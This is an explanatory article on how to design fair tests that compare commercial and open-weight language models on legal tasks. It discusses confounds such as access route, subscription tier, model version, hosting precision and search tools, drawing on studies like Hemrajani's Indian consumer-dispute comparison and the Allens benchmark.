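# Comparing commercial and open-weight language models on the same legal tasks: how to design a fair test

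## What is being compared when several models get the same legal task?

A large language model is a computer program that has been trained on a large amount of text and writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. Lawyers use these models to summarise case files, look for precedents and draft contracts and pleadings. Because lawyers have many models to choose from, researchers, law firms and testing companies compare them by giving several models the same legal question or assignment, scoring the answers and ranking the models by score.

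A model's rank depends partly on the model itself, but also on how the testers accessed it, whether it had a search tool, how they worded the prompt and who graded the answers. Anyone who wants to know whether a law firm could replace a paid service with a model on its own computers has to separate these influences.

### Models, weights and products

A language model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what text it produces for a given prompt. The developer of a commercial model keeps the weights private, so people can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. The best-known commercial models are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download them and run the model. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, as are DeepSeek's and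 many of Alibaba's Qwen models.

"Commercial" here refers to access, not price. Anyone can use a version of ChatGPT for free, and many companies charge to run open-weight models. Open-weight also differs from open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review published by the UK's science ministry, notes that Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions to Llama and does not release the code that trained it. The review describes a scale of access. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next level is models that people can reach only through an app, followed by models with an API, an interface that lets other software send text to the model and get text back, and then models with downloadable weights. At the open end, the developer also releases the training data and code.

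Open-weight models appeal to lawyers partly for confidentiality, since a firm can run one on its own machines without sending client papers to a third party. The loss in quality may be small. The same review put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent tests.

Lawyers rarely use a bare model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found that many of them blur the line between "AI model" and "AI system". They propose that a model consists of its trained weights and its architecture (the design that fixes how the weights combine), while a system is the model plus everything around it, including at least an interface. A Chinese court has already had to make this distinction. It convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat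 of producing obscene material, and it faulted them rather than the underlying model because parts they had added led the model to produce the material.

Those added parts can affect the answer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a restaurant is liable for an insect in a drink. Before the model receives the question, the product may add hidden instructions, run a web search and paste in the results. Afterwards, a filter may change or block the answer. If the reply cites the right judgment, the search may have supplied it. An outsider can't reliably trace what a closed product does to the language model inside it, which Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call the credit assignment problem in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* With open weights, the tester can run the model by itself, which mostly removes the problem.

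### The steps of a comparison

Every comparison has the same few steps. The testers collect questions, write a prompt to put each question to the models, collect the answers, have a person or software mark them, and turn the marks into a ranking. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide from the US standards agency in January 2026, groups the work into three stages: setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

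*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) put the same 50 legal questions in Bengali to two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and to two models from open-weight families, DeepSeek and Llama. A language model marked the answers, and a professional lawyer then marked them again as a check. The lawyer gave GPT-4.1 mini the highest average score, 4.25. Its 0.28-point lead over Gemini was small enough to be chance on 50 questions, but Gemini's 0.54-point lead over Llama was not. The four models therefore fall into two groups, with both commercial models in the higher-scoring one.

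Each step of the test involves choices that can raise or lower a model's ranking. The questions may come from a country whose law barely appears in one model's training text. The prompt may ask for a format that one model handles badly. Answers may come from a chat page or an API, with or without search, and the test may use the first answer or the best of several. A marker may give longer answers higher marks.

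### Kinds of legal task

Six kinds of work turn up again and again in these comparisons, and they test different things.

Issue spotting means picking out the legal questions in a set of facts or documents. In *LexIssue* (2026), models read the claims and defences from Chinese civil suits and write out the legal points on which the parties disagree. Legal research means finding the statutes and judgments that bear on a question. Unlike with most of the six tasks, anyone with a law library can check much of the answer, for example by confirming that the cited cases exist.

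Drafting produces a document with legal effect, such as a contract, a will or a complaint to a court. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic fields, considers drafting promising for automation, especially for small firms, because so much of it is repetitive. In contract review, the model checks a finished contract for clauses that are missing, risky or out of line with a standard. Legal advice tells a client where they stand and what to do next. It has to be correct and understandable to someone with no legal training.

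Applying law to facts, often called legal reasoning, means working from a rule and a set of events to a result, as a judge does. Exams regularly test this skill, so they are a convenient source of questions. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) takes its questions from Indian public law exams. Its long-answer questions come from the exam for advocates-on-record, the lawyers entitled to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Lawyers graded those answers without knowing who or what had written them.

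A model can be good at one of these and useless at another.

### One dispute, five tasks, six competitors

*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) compared five language models and a lawyer on five of the six kinds of task, leaving out contract review. All the tasks came from one consumer dispute, in which a customer finds an insect in a drink, falls ill and seeks compensation from the hotel that served it. The models were ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini and Llama 2, the only open-weight one. The lawyer had one year's experience of litigation, including consumer cases, and was given six hours for each task, with full use of the institution's resources but no AI tools.

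Three research assistants tried different prompts, following the AI companies' guides, and chose a final prompt for each task, which all six competitors received. Hemrajani then shuffled the outputs, with names removed, and gave them to law students, who did not know that a person had written some of them. The students scored each text from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy and comprehensiveness, and guessed whether a human or a machine had written it.

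| Task | What each competitor had to write | Highest rated | Where the lawyer came | Raters who took the lawyer's text for human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue spotting | A one-page summary of the case, from both sides' papers | Claude 3 | Below all five models | 27% |
| Drafting | A complaint to the consumer commission | Claude 3 | Close behind Claude 3 | 61% |
| Advice | An email to the client about possible remedies | GPT-4 | Below all five models | 48% |
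| Research | A list of at least five relevant Indian cases | The lawyer | First | 36% |
| Applying law to facts | A judgment deciding the case | Claude 3 | Below all five on accuracy and comprehensiveness | 24% |

The ranking of the models changes from task to task. Llama 2's case summary was criticized for containing invented evidence, and its draft complaint for following the template too rigidly. Yet its email of advice was among the stronger ones, ahead of those from ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini. On drafting, the lawyer averaged around 3.9, while ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 scored between roughly 3.2 and 3.6.

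The models failed at research. The lawyer won on all three criteria, and a manual check found that every case the models listed was either invented or inapplicable to the facts. This affects how to read the other rows too, because ratings like these mostly reflect how good a text looks to a well-informed reader in a hurry. The students gave high marks for accuracy to several texts by systems that could not produce one usable precedent when asked for five. They also had little time to check. The average student finished in two and a quarter hours, which is four and a half minutes per text, including written comments, if each rated all thirty texts.

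### What else differed between the competitors

A confound is a second difference between the things compared that could explain the difference in their scores. Hemrajani removed two obvious confounds by using the same prompt and hiding the names, but several others remained.

ChatGPT 3.5 was the free version, while Claude 3, GPT-4 and Gemini were paid, advanced models. A low score for ChatGPT 3.5 therefore reflects what OpenAI offered for free in 2024. It is a poor guide to how OpenAI's models compared with those of other companies, because OpenAI's GPT-4 did better than every competitor's model on advice.

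Gemini is the only one of the five models that Hemrajani describes as having internet access. A search tool can completely change the answer to a research question, so Gemini may have been doing a different task from the others. Its cases failed the manual check, as the other models' cases did, but we can't tell from the scores whether Gemini searched and found nothing useful, never searched, or would have done even worse without search.

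Hemrajani used Llama 2 through Poe, a service that offers many companies' models. Such a service can add instructions, limit how much text a model can take in, or run a compressed copy of the weights to save money. There is no evidence that Poe did any of this to Llama 2 in April 2024. But Llama 2 was the only open-weight model in the study and also the only model that Hemrajani lists as accessed through an intermediary, so we can't use the scores to separate the effect of open weights from the effect of the intermediary. Even if Llama 2 had been accessed directly, one model would be weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

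Each system also produced only one output per task. Language models give different answers to the same prompt on different occasions, so a second draft from Claude 3 might have scored lower, or one from Llama 2 higher. Adding more student raters would not have helped. It would have measured more precisely what law students think of one particular email, but the sample would still have included only one email from GPT-4. The five tasks don't make up for this, because they were all based on the same scenario, in which an insect was found in a drink.

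Hemrajani's account also has two inconsistencies. It reports 50 participants, but the percentages don't fit that number. On the advice task, 18 raters thought a human wrote GPT-4's email, and 16 thought a human wrote the lawyer's. The results give these as 55% and 48%, but out of 50 they would be 36% and 32%. Those two percentages, and all the others for guesses about authorship, are correct for 33 participants. Perhaps some of the 50 didn't finish the survey, which took over two hours. The second inconsistency is in the issue-spotting rankings. Hemrajani puts the lawyer's summary below all the models, but names ChatGPT 3.5 as the lowest-rated model in one paragraph and Llama 2 in another. This leaves it unclear whether a commercial or an open-weight model was rated lowest among the models.

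The model scores are out of date in any case, because all five models are from April 2024 or earlier and their developers have since replaced them several times. Invented cases were common then, and not only in India. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 test on US federal cases in which GPT-4 hallucinated (stated false things as fact) 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), researchers gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. GPT-5.1, the newest of the eight, produced hallucinated citations at a rate of 6.57%, which is far lower than the rates in the 2024 tests but higher than that of an August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

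The best current models do better still on statutes. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of statutes and invented none, while a weaker model, GLM 5.3 Flash, invented 14.9% of the sections it cited. Getting a section number right is a different task from recalling a judgment, so these figures don't form a single trend. Hallucinations are still a problem in practice. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. For Indian law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on 60 contract cases and reports a severe mismatch between the models' confidence and their accuracy. The mismatch was clearest where Parliament had recently changed the rule, as in 2018, when it made a discretionary remedy for breach of contract mandatory.

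### Three questions a comparison can answer

Whether confounds such as Gemini's internet access made the test unfair depends on what the comparison was for. A law firm choosing a subscription would want Gemini tested with its search tool on, because the firm would be paying for a product that includes search.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a useful distinction between marking answers and producing them. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The same graders should always apply the same criteria to every model's answers. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on what the testers want to learn. For legal comparisons, this involves three questions.

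| Question | What the testers hold equal | What they let differ | What a win shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better under identical conditions? | Prompt, legal sources, tools, settings, number of tries | Only the model | The model is stronger under those conditions |
| Which product serves a user better as sold? | The user's request and the level of subscription | Search, hidden instructions, filters, default settings | The whole package is better, for whatever reason |
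| Which system does best when each is set up well? | The time, money and practice questions for setting up | Prompts, settings and tools, fitted to each model | A skilled user can get more out of it |

Identical conditions suit a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself is the reason for a better answer, because nothing else can then explain the difference. Such conditions are fairly easy to arrange with open-weight models but hard with commercial ones. Michaelov and colleagues consider comparisons involving commercial models reliable "only in principle", since the company may change the model without notice or add hidden parts even behind an API. That standard is strict, since an API does at least remove the chat page and much of what comes with it, and a tester who records the version and the date has something worth publishing. Still, the caution applies mostly to commercial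 models, because the tester has to take their setup largely on trust but can inspect that of an open-weight model.

Giving every model the same prompt can still skew a comparison, because the prompt may work well for Claude and poorly for Llama. The results then reflect the prompt as much as the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that when a prompt works poorly on a model, the results reveal little about what the model could do with a better one.

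A test of products as sold compares how well they perform without trying to explain the differences. The tester types what an ordinary lawyer would type into the service that lawyer would buy, and keeps the default settings. Hidden instructions and built-in search are part of the product being tested, so switching them off would spoil the test. Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed products can in principle be compared this way, provided the version stays fixed and nobody claims to know why one did better. That is often enough for a buyer. Choosing an open-weight equivalent is harder because a set of weights has no default subscription. Someone has to decide whether the fair comparison for a paid chatbot is a hosted version of the open model, a firm's own installation, or a legal product built on it.

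Setting each system up well is closer to what a large firm with technical staff would do before committing to one. The testers adjust the prompt, settings and tools for each model until it performs as well as they can make it. They must put equal effort into each model. If they tune one for a week and another for an afternoon, the scores will again reflect differences in setup as well as differences between the models. They also need separate questions for tuning, because a prompt tuned on the test questions will look better than it is.

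A single test run cannot compare models under identical conditions, as sold, and set up well, because each comparison treats search differently. Identical conditions require testers to turn search off for every model or give every model the same search tool. Testing products as sold means leaving search on only where the company includes it. Testing systems set up well means giving each model the search arrangement that works best with it. The three comparisons can have different winners without any of the results being wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A answers 70 of 100 legal questions correctly from memory and model B answers 60, so A wins under identical conditions. The product built on B includes search and gets 85 right, while A's product has none and stays at 70, so B wins as sold. A capable engineer then connects A to a legal database and gets 90 right, while the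 same effort on B gets 87, so A wins when both are set up well.

Testers can run more than one experiment on the same questions. *LexIssue* partly does this by testing models with plain instructions, then with added legal guidance, then with five reference entries from a database of legal issues, which shows how much each addition helps. The main obstacle is the time marking takes. With five models, five tasks and three designs, Hemrajani's students would have had to mark 75 machine-written texts and five from the lawyer, which would have taken each student about six hours at the pace they kept.

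Hemrajani's design combines features of tests for all three questions. The models received the same prompts, as in a test under identical conditions, but they differed in price, internet access and how the study accessed them. Those differences would fit a test of products as sold, but three assistants had polished the prompts more than most users would. Polished prompts would fit a test of systems set up well, but the study used one prompt per task for all five models. Claude 3's first place in drafting therefore means that, in April 2024, law students preferred the one complaint it produced from that prompt to the one complaint from each of the others.

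## Does it matter which version, subscription or host of a model is tested?

The version, subscription or host sometimes matters enough to change which model wins. A name like ChatGPT or Llama covers several models, and each can be accessed in several ways. Hemrajani's use of the free ChatGPT 3.5 and of Llama 2 on Poe was an early example of this problem, which other testers have since measured.

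### From the question to the model and back

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord can keep a deposit. The service first checks the tenant's access tier (free, paid or enterprise), which determines the models they can use and the number of questions they can ask. It may also send the question to a larger or smaller model without telling the tenant. It then adds hidden instructions and perhaps notes from the tenant's earlier chats. A particular version of the model writes the answer, with the settings the company chose and whatever search tools and filters the product includes.

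A chatbot test includes the whole chain, while an API test removes much of it. In an API test, the tester writes the instructions, picks the model by its technical name, controls some of the settings and gets tools only on request, but the company still controls the routing.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured the difference between API and chatbot results by sending identical prompts by both routes to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. The prompts came from nine general tests, none of them specifically legal. The researchers asked every question five times by each route, always in a fresh chat, and submitted the API and chatbot prompts within seconds of each other. They switched off memory and tools. Gemini's web search could not be switched off, so they told the model not to use it.

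All seven systems scored higher through the API than on the chat page, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The rankings also changed. On one common-sense test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% on the chat page. Across the nine tests, the correlation between the API and chat-page rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

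The average gap probably overstates the effect on questions of legal knowledge. Much of it comes from a flattery test, in which people describe a quarrel and the model can side with them whatever they did. The gap was almost 12 points on that test and averaged about 2.4 points on the other eight. (Flattery still matters in legal advice, since a client with a grievance usually wants to hear that they are in the right.) On a test of factual knowledge across many fields, the API lead was 3.9 points, but the ranking hardly changed because the systems' scores were far apart, ranging from roughly 12% to 63%. The ranking did change where scores were close together. A change of route can therefore reorder a legal ranking in which the top three models are a point or two apart.

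Testers can't simply correct for whether they used the chat page or the API. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to their API prompts, which made the answers about as inconsistent as those on the chat page but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the chat page and the API used the same version of the model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models.

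Similar accuracy scores can also hide differences that matter to lawyers. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website, used without logging in, with the API on 401 questions about bias and safety. Accuracy differed by only two or three points. But with search on, the website and the API often cited different sources for the same question, even when their answers agreed. This difference matters in legal research because a lawyer needs the source as well as the answer.

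The chat and API versions of a model can also differ in how often they tell people to get help. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the chat version of ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often as the API version. Anyone marking legal answers on whether they send the client to a lawyer should at least check whether that also depends on using the chat version or the API.

### What a subscription buys

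Paying often gets the user a different model. *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination* compared free and premium versions from three companies on the same medical questions. The premium version scored higher in each case, by 8.6 points for ChatGPT, 7.6 for Gemini and 5.1 for Claude. The free ChatGPT was GPT-3.5 and the paid one was GPT-4o, so the difference between ChatGPT tiers was a difference between two models.

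Pooling free and paid tiers across companies is less informative. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* reported a median score of 42 for the quality of paid chatbots' health information, against 33 for free ones. But Grok and Perplexity appeared only in the paid group, and Copilot and DeepSeek only in the free group, so the gap could reflect differences between companies rather than tiers. The Open University handled this better in an early legal test by testing the free ChatGPT 3.5 and the paid ChatGPT 4 separately on the same six questions.

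The differences between subscription tiers also change over time. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats and gave Plus and Pro subscribers an option meant to produce more reliable answers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026). Tiers also differ in their tools. Plus and Pro users, but not Free or Go users, could set up tasks that start when an email arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

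Usage limits can disrupt a test. Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, reported that OpenAI had made a billing mistake when it launched GPT-6.2, and that after the correction paying users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. The Chinese technology site ifanr reported in *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026) that from December 2026, advanced reasoning chats on the Plus, Pro and Business plans share one allowance with ChatGPT's agent and coding tools, while quick "Instant" chats are unaffected. A team that runs out halfway through its legal questions has to wait, open another account or finish with the quicker model. Switching models would spoil the comparison, and the product may change while the team waits. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions per three-hour window, and their data collection ran from 6 March to 24 May 2026.

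### New versions and silent changes

The version can determine whether a chatbot gives legal advice at all. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models for answers that would count as practising law without a licence, and found that newer models were significantly more likely to give them. Claude Fable 5 gave legal advice more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 in 60 of 65 test cases, and its overall rate was 35.6 points higher. The two models also differ in size, so age may not explain the whole gap. Under the audit's standard, any rate above zero is a failure, but a marker looking for helpful answers would prefer the newer model. A study that reports a result only for "Claude" omits the version, which readers need to know.

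Companies can also change a chatbot without announcing it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports tests in which chatbots were repeatedly asked to score a pseudo-scientific claim. After an unannounced patch, the web version of Grok settled on a score of 71. By February 2026 the website was running Grok 4.1 Fast, and 13 of 15 runs returned zero. The API, under the same model name, still gave a steady 75. Testing only the website would have produced opposite findings a few months apart, a change that testing only the API would have missed.

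A precise API name helps readers identify the version tested. Wang and colleagues accessed one OpenAI model as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05", which includes a date, and another as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest". A year later, a reader can't tell from the second name which version was "latest" on the day of the test.

### The Allens benchmark

The Australian law firm Allens ran into most of these problems when it tested chatbots on Australian law in 2024 and again in 2025. Its benchmark has 30 questions that a client would normally take to a competent mid-level specialist. They cover contract, intellectual property, data privacy, employment, real estate, dispute resolution, corporate, competition, tax and banking law. Some require a summary of the law, some an interpretation of a contract clause, and some both.

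In the method Allens (2025) describes, every model gets the same opening prompt, which tells it to answer concisely as an experienced Australian lawyer and to cite relevant authority. The testers put each question to each model three times, without follow-up questions, which gives 90 answers per model. In 2024 they started a new session each time (Stiel, Bloch and colleagues, *Lawyer or language model?*). Senior lawyers mark each answer out of 10, with up to five marks for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. A single invented citation reduces the citation mark to zero.

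The testers used public chatbots, to approximate what a lay user would do. The 2024 results therefore need a middle column:

| Name in the 2024 ranking | What the testers used | Average out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Microsoft's fine-tuned version, in Bing Copilot with web search on | 5.27 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity's chatbot, which combined GPT-3.5 with two models built on open weights | 4.27 |
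| Claude 2 | Claude 2.1 in Anthropic's chatbot | 3.99 |
| Llama 2 | The 70-billion-parameter version, in Perplexity Labs | 3.74 |
| Gemini 1 | Gemini 1.0 Pro in Google's chatbot | 3.64 |

The winner was a Microsoft product, and its one-point lead may come from OpenAI's model, Microsoft's extra training or the search results. The scores don't show how much each contributed. Llama 2's fourth place is also misleading. It came second on substance, with 2.03 out of 5 against 2.38 for GPT-4, but averaged only 0.61 out of 3 on citations. One of its answers cited five cases, all fictional. Gemini 1 changed a real English case against the airline EasyJet into an Australian one against Jetstar.

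Allens asked the same questions again in April 2025, and 23 senior lawyers marked the answers. The seven entries covered six models: OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o (tested with and without search), DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 1.5. GPT-4o had the highest average score, slightly ahead of o1, which was more consistent. DeepSeek R1, the only open-weight model, came next, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1 all beat the best score from 2024.

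Scores varied a lot between questions and areas of law, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o and o1 each produced high-quality answers, averaging at least 8 out of 10 over three attempts, on only six of the 30 questions. DeepSeek was the only model to score a perfect 10 on all three attempts at one question. GPT-4o did much better than o1 on banking and real estate, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the older Gemini 1.5 did best on corporate law. The models also repeatedly brought in foreign law. For example, nearly every answer to a question about a gene-editing patent included the "doctrine of equivalents", which is not part of Australian patent law.

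Allens' citation averages are unusable because they are inconsistent. In one passage, Gemini 1.5 averages 1.19 and o1 has the best citation score. In another, Gemini 1.5 averages 0.64 and GPT-4o has the best score.

The improvement between 2024 and 2025 is also hard to measure. The average substance score rose from 1.92 to 4.3 out of 5, and the models no doubt got better, but the marking also changed. In 2024 Allens did not try to even out differences between strict and generous markers, whereas in 2025 a central team moderated the scores. The ranking within 2025 is therefore more reliable than the size of the increase.

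Even that ranking compares chatbots. Allens tested R1 in DeepSeek's own chatbot, so the result may not hold for a law firm that downloads only the model's weights to keep client documents in-house. The same uncertainty affects smaller findings. Gemini 2.0 often opened with "Righto, let's break down the" question, and Allens attributed the chatty tone to how the developers had tuned the model. The chatbot's hidden instructions could equally explain it, and asking the same questions through the API could have settled the matter.

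Expert marking takes time, so new models can come out before the results do. When Stiel, Chen and Tridgell (2025) introduced the results in *Breakthroughs and pitfalls* on 26 June 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 were already out. The 2024 edition had the same problem. As of early December 2026 there is no sign of a third edition, so the benchmark is now mainly useful as a design to copy or improve.

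### Same weights, different hosts

The version of an open-weight model is easy to specify because the weights are files and each revision has an identifier. But many law firms will rent access from a host, a company that runs published weights on its own machines, and hosts make choices that affect the answers.

The best-known choice a host makes is numerical precision. The host can round the weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4, so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. This rounding, called quantization, introduces small errors that can add up over a long answer. Some developers now publish their weights partly in 4-bit form, so low precision isn't suspicious in itself. It is more useful to compare the host's precision with the precision the developer recommends.

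Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and services, runs a model's official weights itself, in the way the developer recommends, and expresses each host's result as a percentage of this reference. The three tests cover hard academic questions, long documents and the use of tools. In late 2026, its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed fifteen hosts of an open-weight model from OpenAI. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference, and the figures above 100% may well be chance. The others scored 93%, 92%, 90%, 81% and 78% (Google Vertex). Price was a poor guide, because the cheapest host per task matched the reference and the most expensive reached 92%.

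These tests use questions chosen to expose bad hosting, so the gaps on short legal questions may be smaller. But legal work commonly involves long documents and tools, and hosts often make mistakes with both. A host may limit the model's context window, which is how much text it can read at once, and cut off the end of a long contract. A limit on output can stop a model before it has finished working. For GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, the hosts with the tightest output limits got half the reference score or less on the hard academic questions, but most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

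A host's default settings can lower a model's score, as rounding can. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, August 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored between 36.7% and 93.3% on a mathematics contest, depending on the host. The lowest score came from a company that sells heavily compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because old software ignored the tester's request for high reasoning effort and used medium. Microsoft fixed the fault, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days. Researchers who tested the model on legal tasks through Azure before the fix could have mistaken the host's fault for a weakness in the model.

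Formatting errors are harder to spot. A language model reads a conversation as one long string of text, in which a small file called the chat template inserts markers to show who is speaking. vLLM is a popular program for running open-weight models. Its *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, written by a contributor, describes a test of 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, many of which called for a tool. The model made 1,286 successful tool calls on the developer's own API but only 218 on vLLM. vLLM had silently dropped the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead. A second bug inserted stray computer code into the prompt. After repairs to the template, with the weights unchanged, the number of successful calls on vLLM rose to about 1,000. Much of the remaining gap came from an extra component in the developer's API that stops the model from calling tools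 it hasn't been offered. In a legal test, similar errors might prevent a model from searching for precedents.

Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, now publishes a set of checks for hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many odd scores to incorrect randomness settings and describes differences between Moonshot's own API and other hosts as widespread. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it has a motive to find fault with competing hosts, but the vLLM case supports its complaint, and anyone can run most of the checks.

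Outsiders have trouble detecting when a host has changed the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a host could, by accident or on purpose, advertise one model and serve a smaller one, one with rounded weights, a retrained one or a different company's. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that an auditor who sees only the answers can sometimes detect 4-bit rounding, depending on the model and the questions asked. A legal tester will usually do better to run the weights directly, or to give a sample of the questions to two hosts and compare the marks.

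Bad hosting mostly lowers scores, so a careless comparison is likely to underrate open-weight models. Testing commercial models through their chat websites can lower their scores too. A study may therefore favour one side if it tests Claude through an API and Llama through a cheap host, or DeepSeek through an API and ChatGPT through its website.

### A specimen record

Some researchers already report part of this in checklists. The checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers the access route, the exact API name and version, and whether each question started a new conversation. The study used a gateway, a service that passes requests on to other companies. When an open-weight model is reached through a gateway, the record should also name the host behind it.

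The example below is for an imaginary law firm that asks two models 30 questions, three times each. The technical details in the last column follow a reference set-up in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*.

| Item | Commercial model in a chatbot | Open-weight model on the firm's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | GPT-6.2 Astra, as shown in the menu; exact version not disclosed | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, revision 1bae0e1 |
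| Date and time | 1 December 2026, 09:00–15:00 UTC | 1 December 2026, 09:00–15:00 UTC |
| Route | ChatGPT website, new chat for each question | Local API, no earlier messages |
| Access tier | Business | None |
| Host | OpenAI | The firm, on four Nvidia GB200 chips with vLLM 0.31.0 |
| Precision | Not disclosed | As published: part 4-bit, part 8-bit |
| Settings | Search and memory off; other settings at the company's defaults | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, maximum reasoning effort, context limit of 458,752 tokens |
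| Hidden instructions | Present, wording unknown | None; chat template as supplied with the weights |
| Failed requests | 2 of 90, both repeated within the hour | 0 of 90 |

Failed requests are easy to overlook. In Artificial Analysis' list of hosts for gpt-oss-120b, one host failed to answer 31.6% of requests. A study that marks those as wrong answers without reporting it will rank the model far too low.

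## How should internet access and legal sources be matched?

A language model with a search tool can look up a legal rule that a model without one would have to recall from training. Its score then also depends on whether it searches, what it searches for, which results it relies on and how carefully it reads them. Ranking models against each other is therefore unfair if only some of them can search. Hemrajani's research task had this problem, since only Gemini had internet access.

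Access to the internet and legal sources can make a very large difference to scores. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 13 commercial and open-weight models 413 research questions on US law, all written by practising lawyers. Each model answered every question once with tools (web search, a database of court opinions and a page reader) and once without. An answer passed only if it met every requirement on the lawyers' list and its citations passed a check. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions with tools and 8.7% without. Across all the models, the pass rate was on average 22.5 percentage points lower without tools. The weakest model with tools passed 12.6%, more than the strongest model without them.

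The order of the models also changed. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 6.5% of the questions and the open-weight GLM-5.2 passed 3.4%. With tools, GLM-5.2 passed 31.2% and Gemini 20.8%. Gemini's lead without tools was only about 13 questions, so it may not mean much, but GLM's lead with tools was 43. The models without tools also had to answer in a single step, while those with tools could take many, which may explain some of the drop in scores without tools.

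### Four designs

Testers have four main ways to deal with search.

| Design | What a difference in scores reflects | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Closed book: search off for every model | How much law each model remembers and how well it applies it | How well each model does research |
| On and off: one model, tested both ways | What search is worth to that model | Whether other models would gain as much |
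| Open book with one tool: every model gets the same search tool | Searching, reading and applying the law, helped by memory | How good each company's own search is |
| Sources supplied: the same legal texts in every prompt | Mostly how well each model applies law to facts | Whether the model could have found those texts |

A closed-book test is easy to arrange through an API but can be impossible on a chat page, as Wang and colleagues found with Gemini. A closed-book ranking helps show what a model has learned, but it is a poor guide to legal research because a firm would connect a model it used for research to outside sources.

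Testing the same model with search on and off is the cleanest way to measure the effect of search, since nothing else changes, but the result applies only to that model. A model may not search even when it can, so the tester should record how often it does.

In an open-book comparison of commercial and open-weight models, it is usually fairest to give every model the same search tool, because chatbots often come with a search engine and downloaded weights never do. However, the commercial models then lose the search their developers built for them. The shared tool may also cover one country's cases badly, or return results in a form that suits some models better than others.

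Supplying the sources removes searching from the test, but the choice of texts reveals part of the answer. For example, including the statute on time limits for claims strongly hints that the claim may be too late. Adding provisions that don't affect the answer weakens the hint.

The record of any open-book test should include the dates, the search queries and the pages the model opened, because web pages change and a search can turn up the test's own answers.

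### One set of Thai questions under three conditions

The same models answered the same questions closed book, open book and with sources supplied in *NitiBench+*, the Thai test in which Claude Fable 5.1 cited thousands of sections of statute from memory without inventing one. The researchers tested 33 models, 13 commercial and 20 open-weight, on 500 questions that they keep unpublished. The questions cover 17 fields, from family law to government contracts. Each gives the facts of a real case from one of three high courts, and the model has to give the verdict, the reasoning and the sections that apply.

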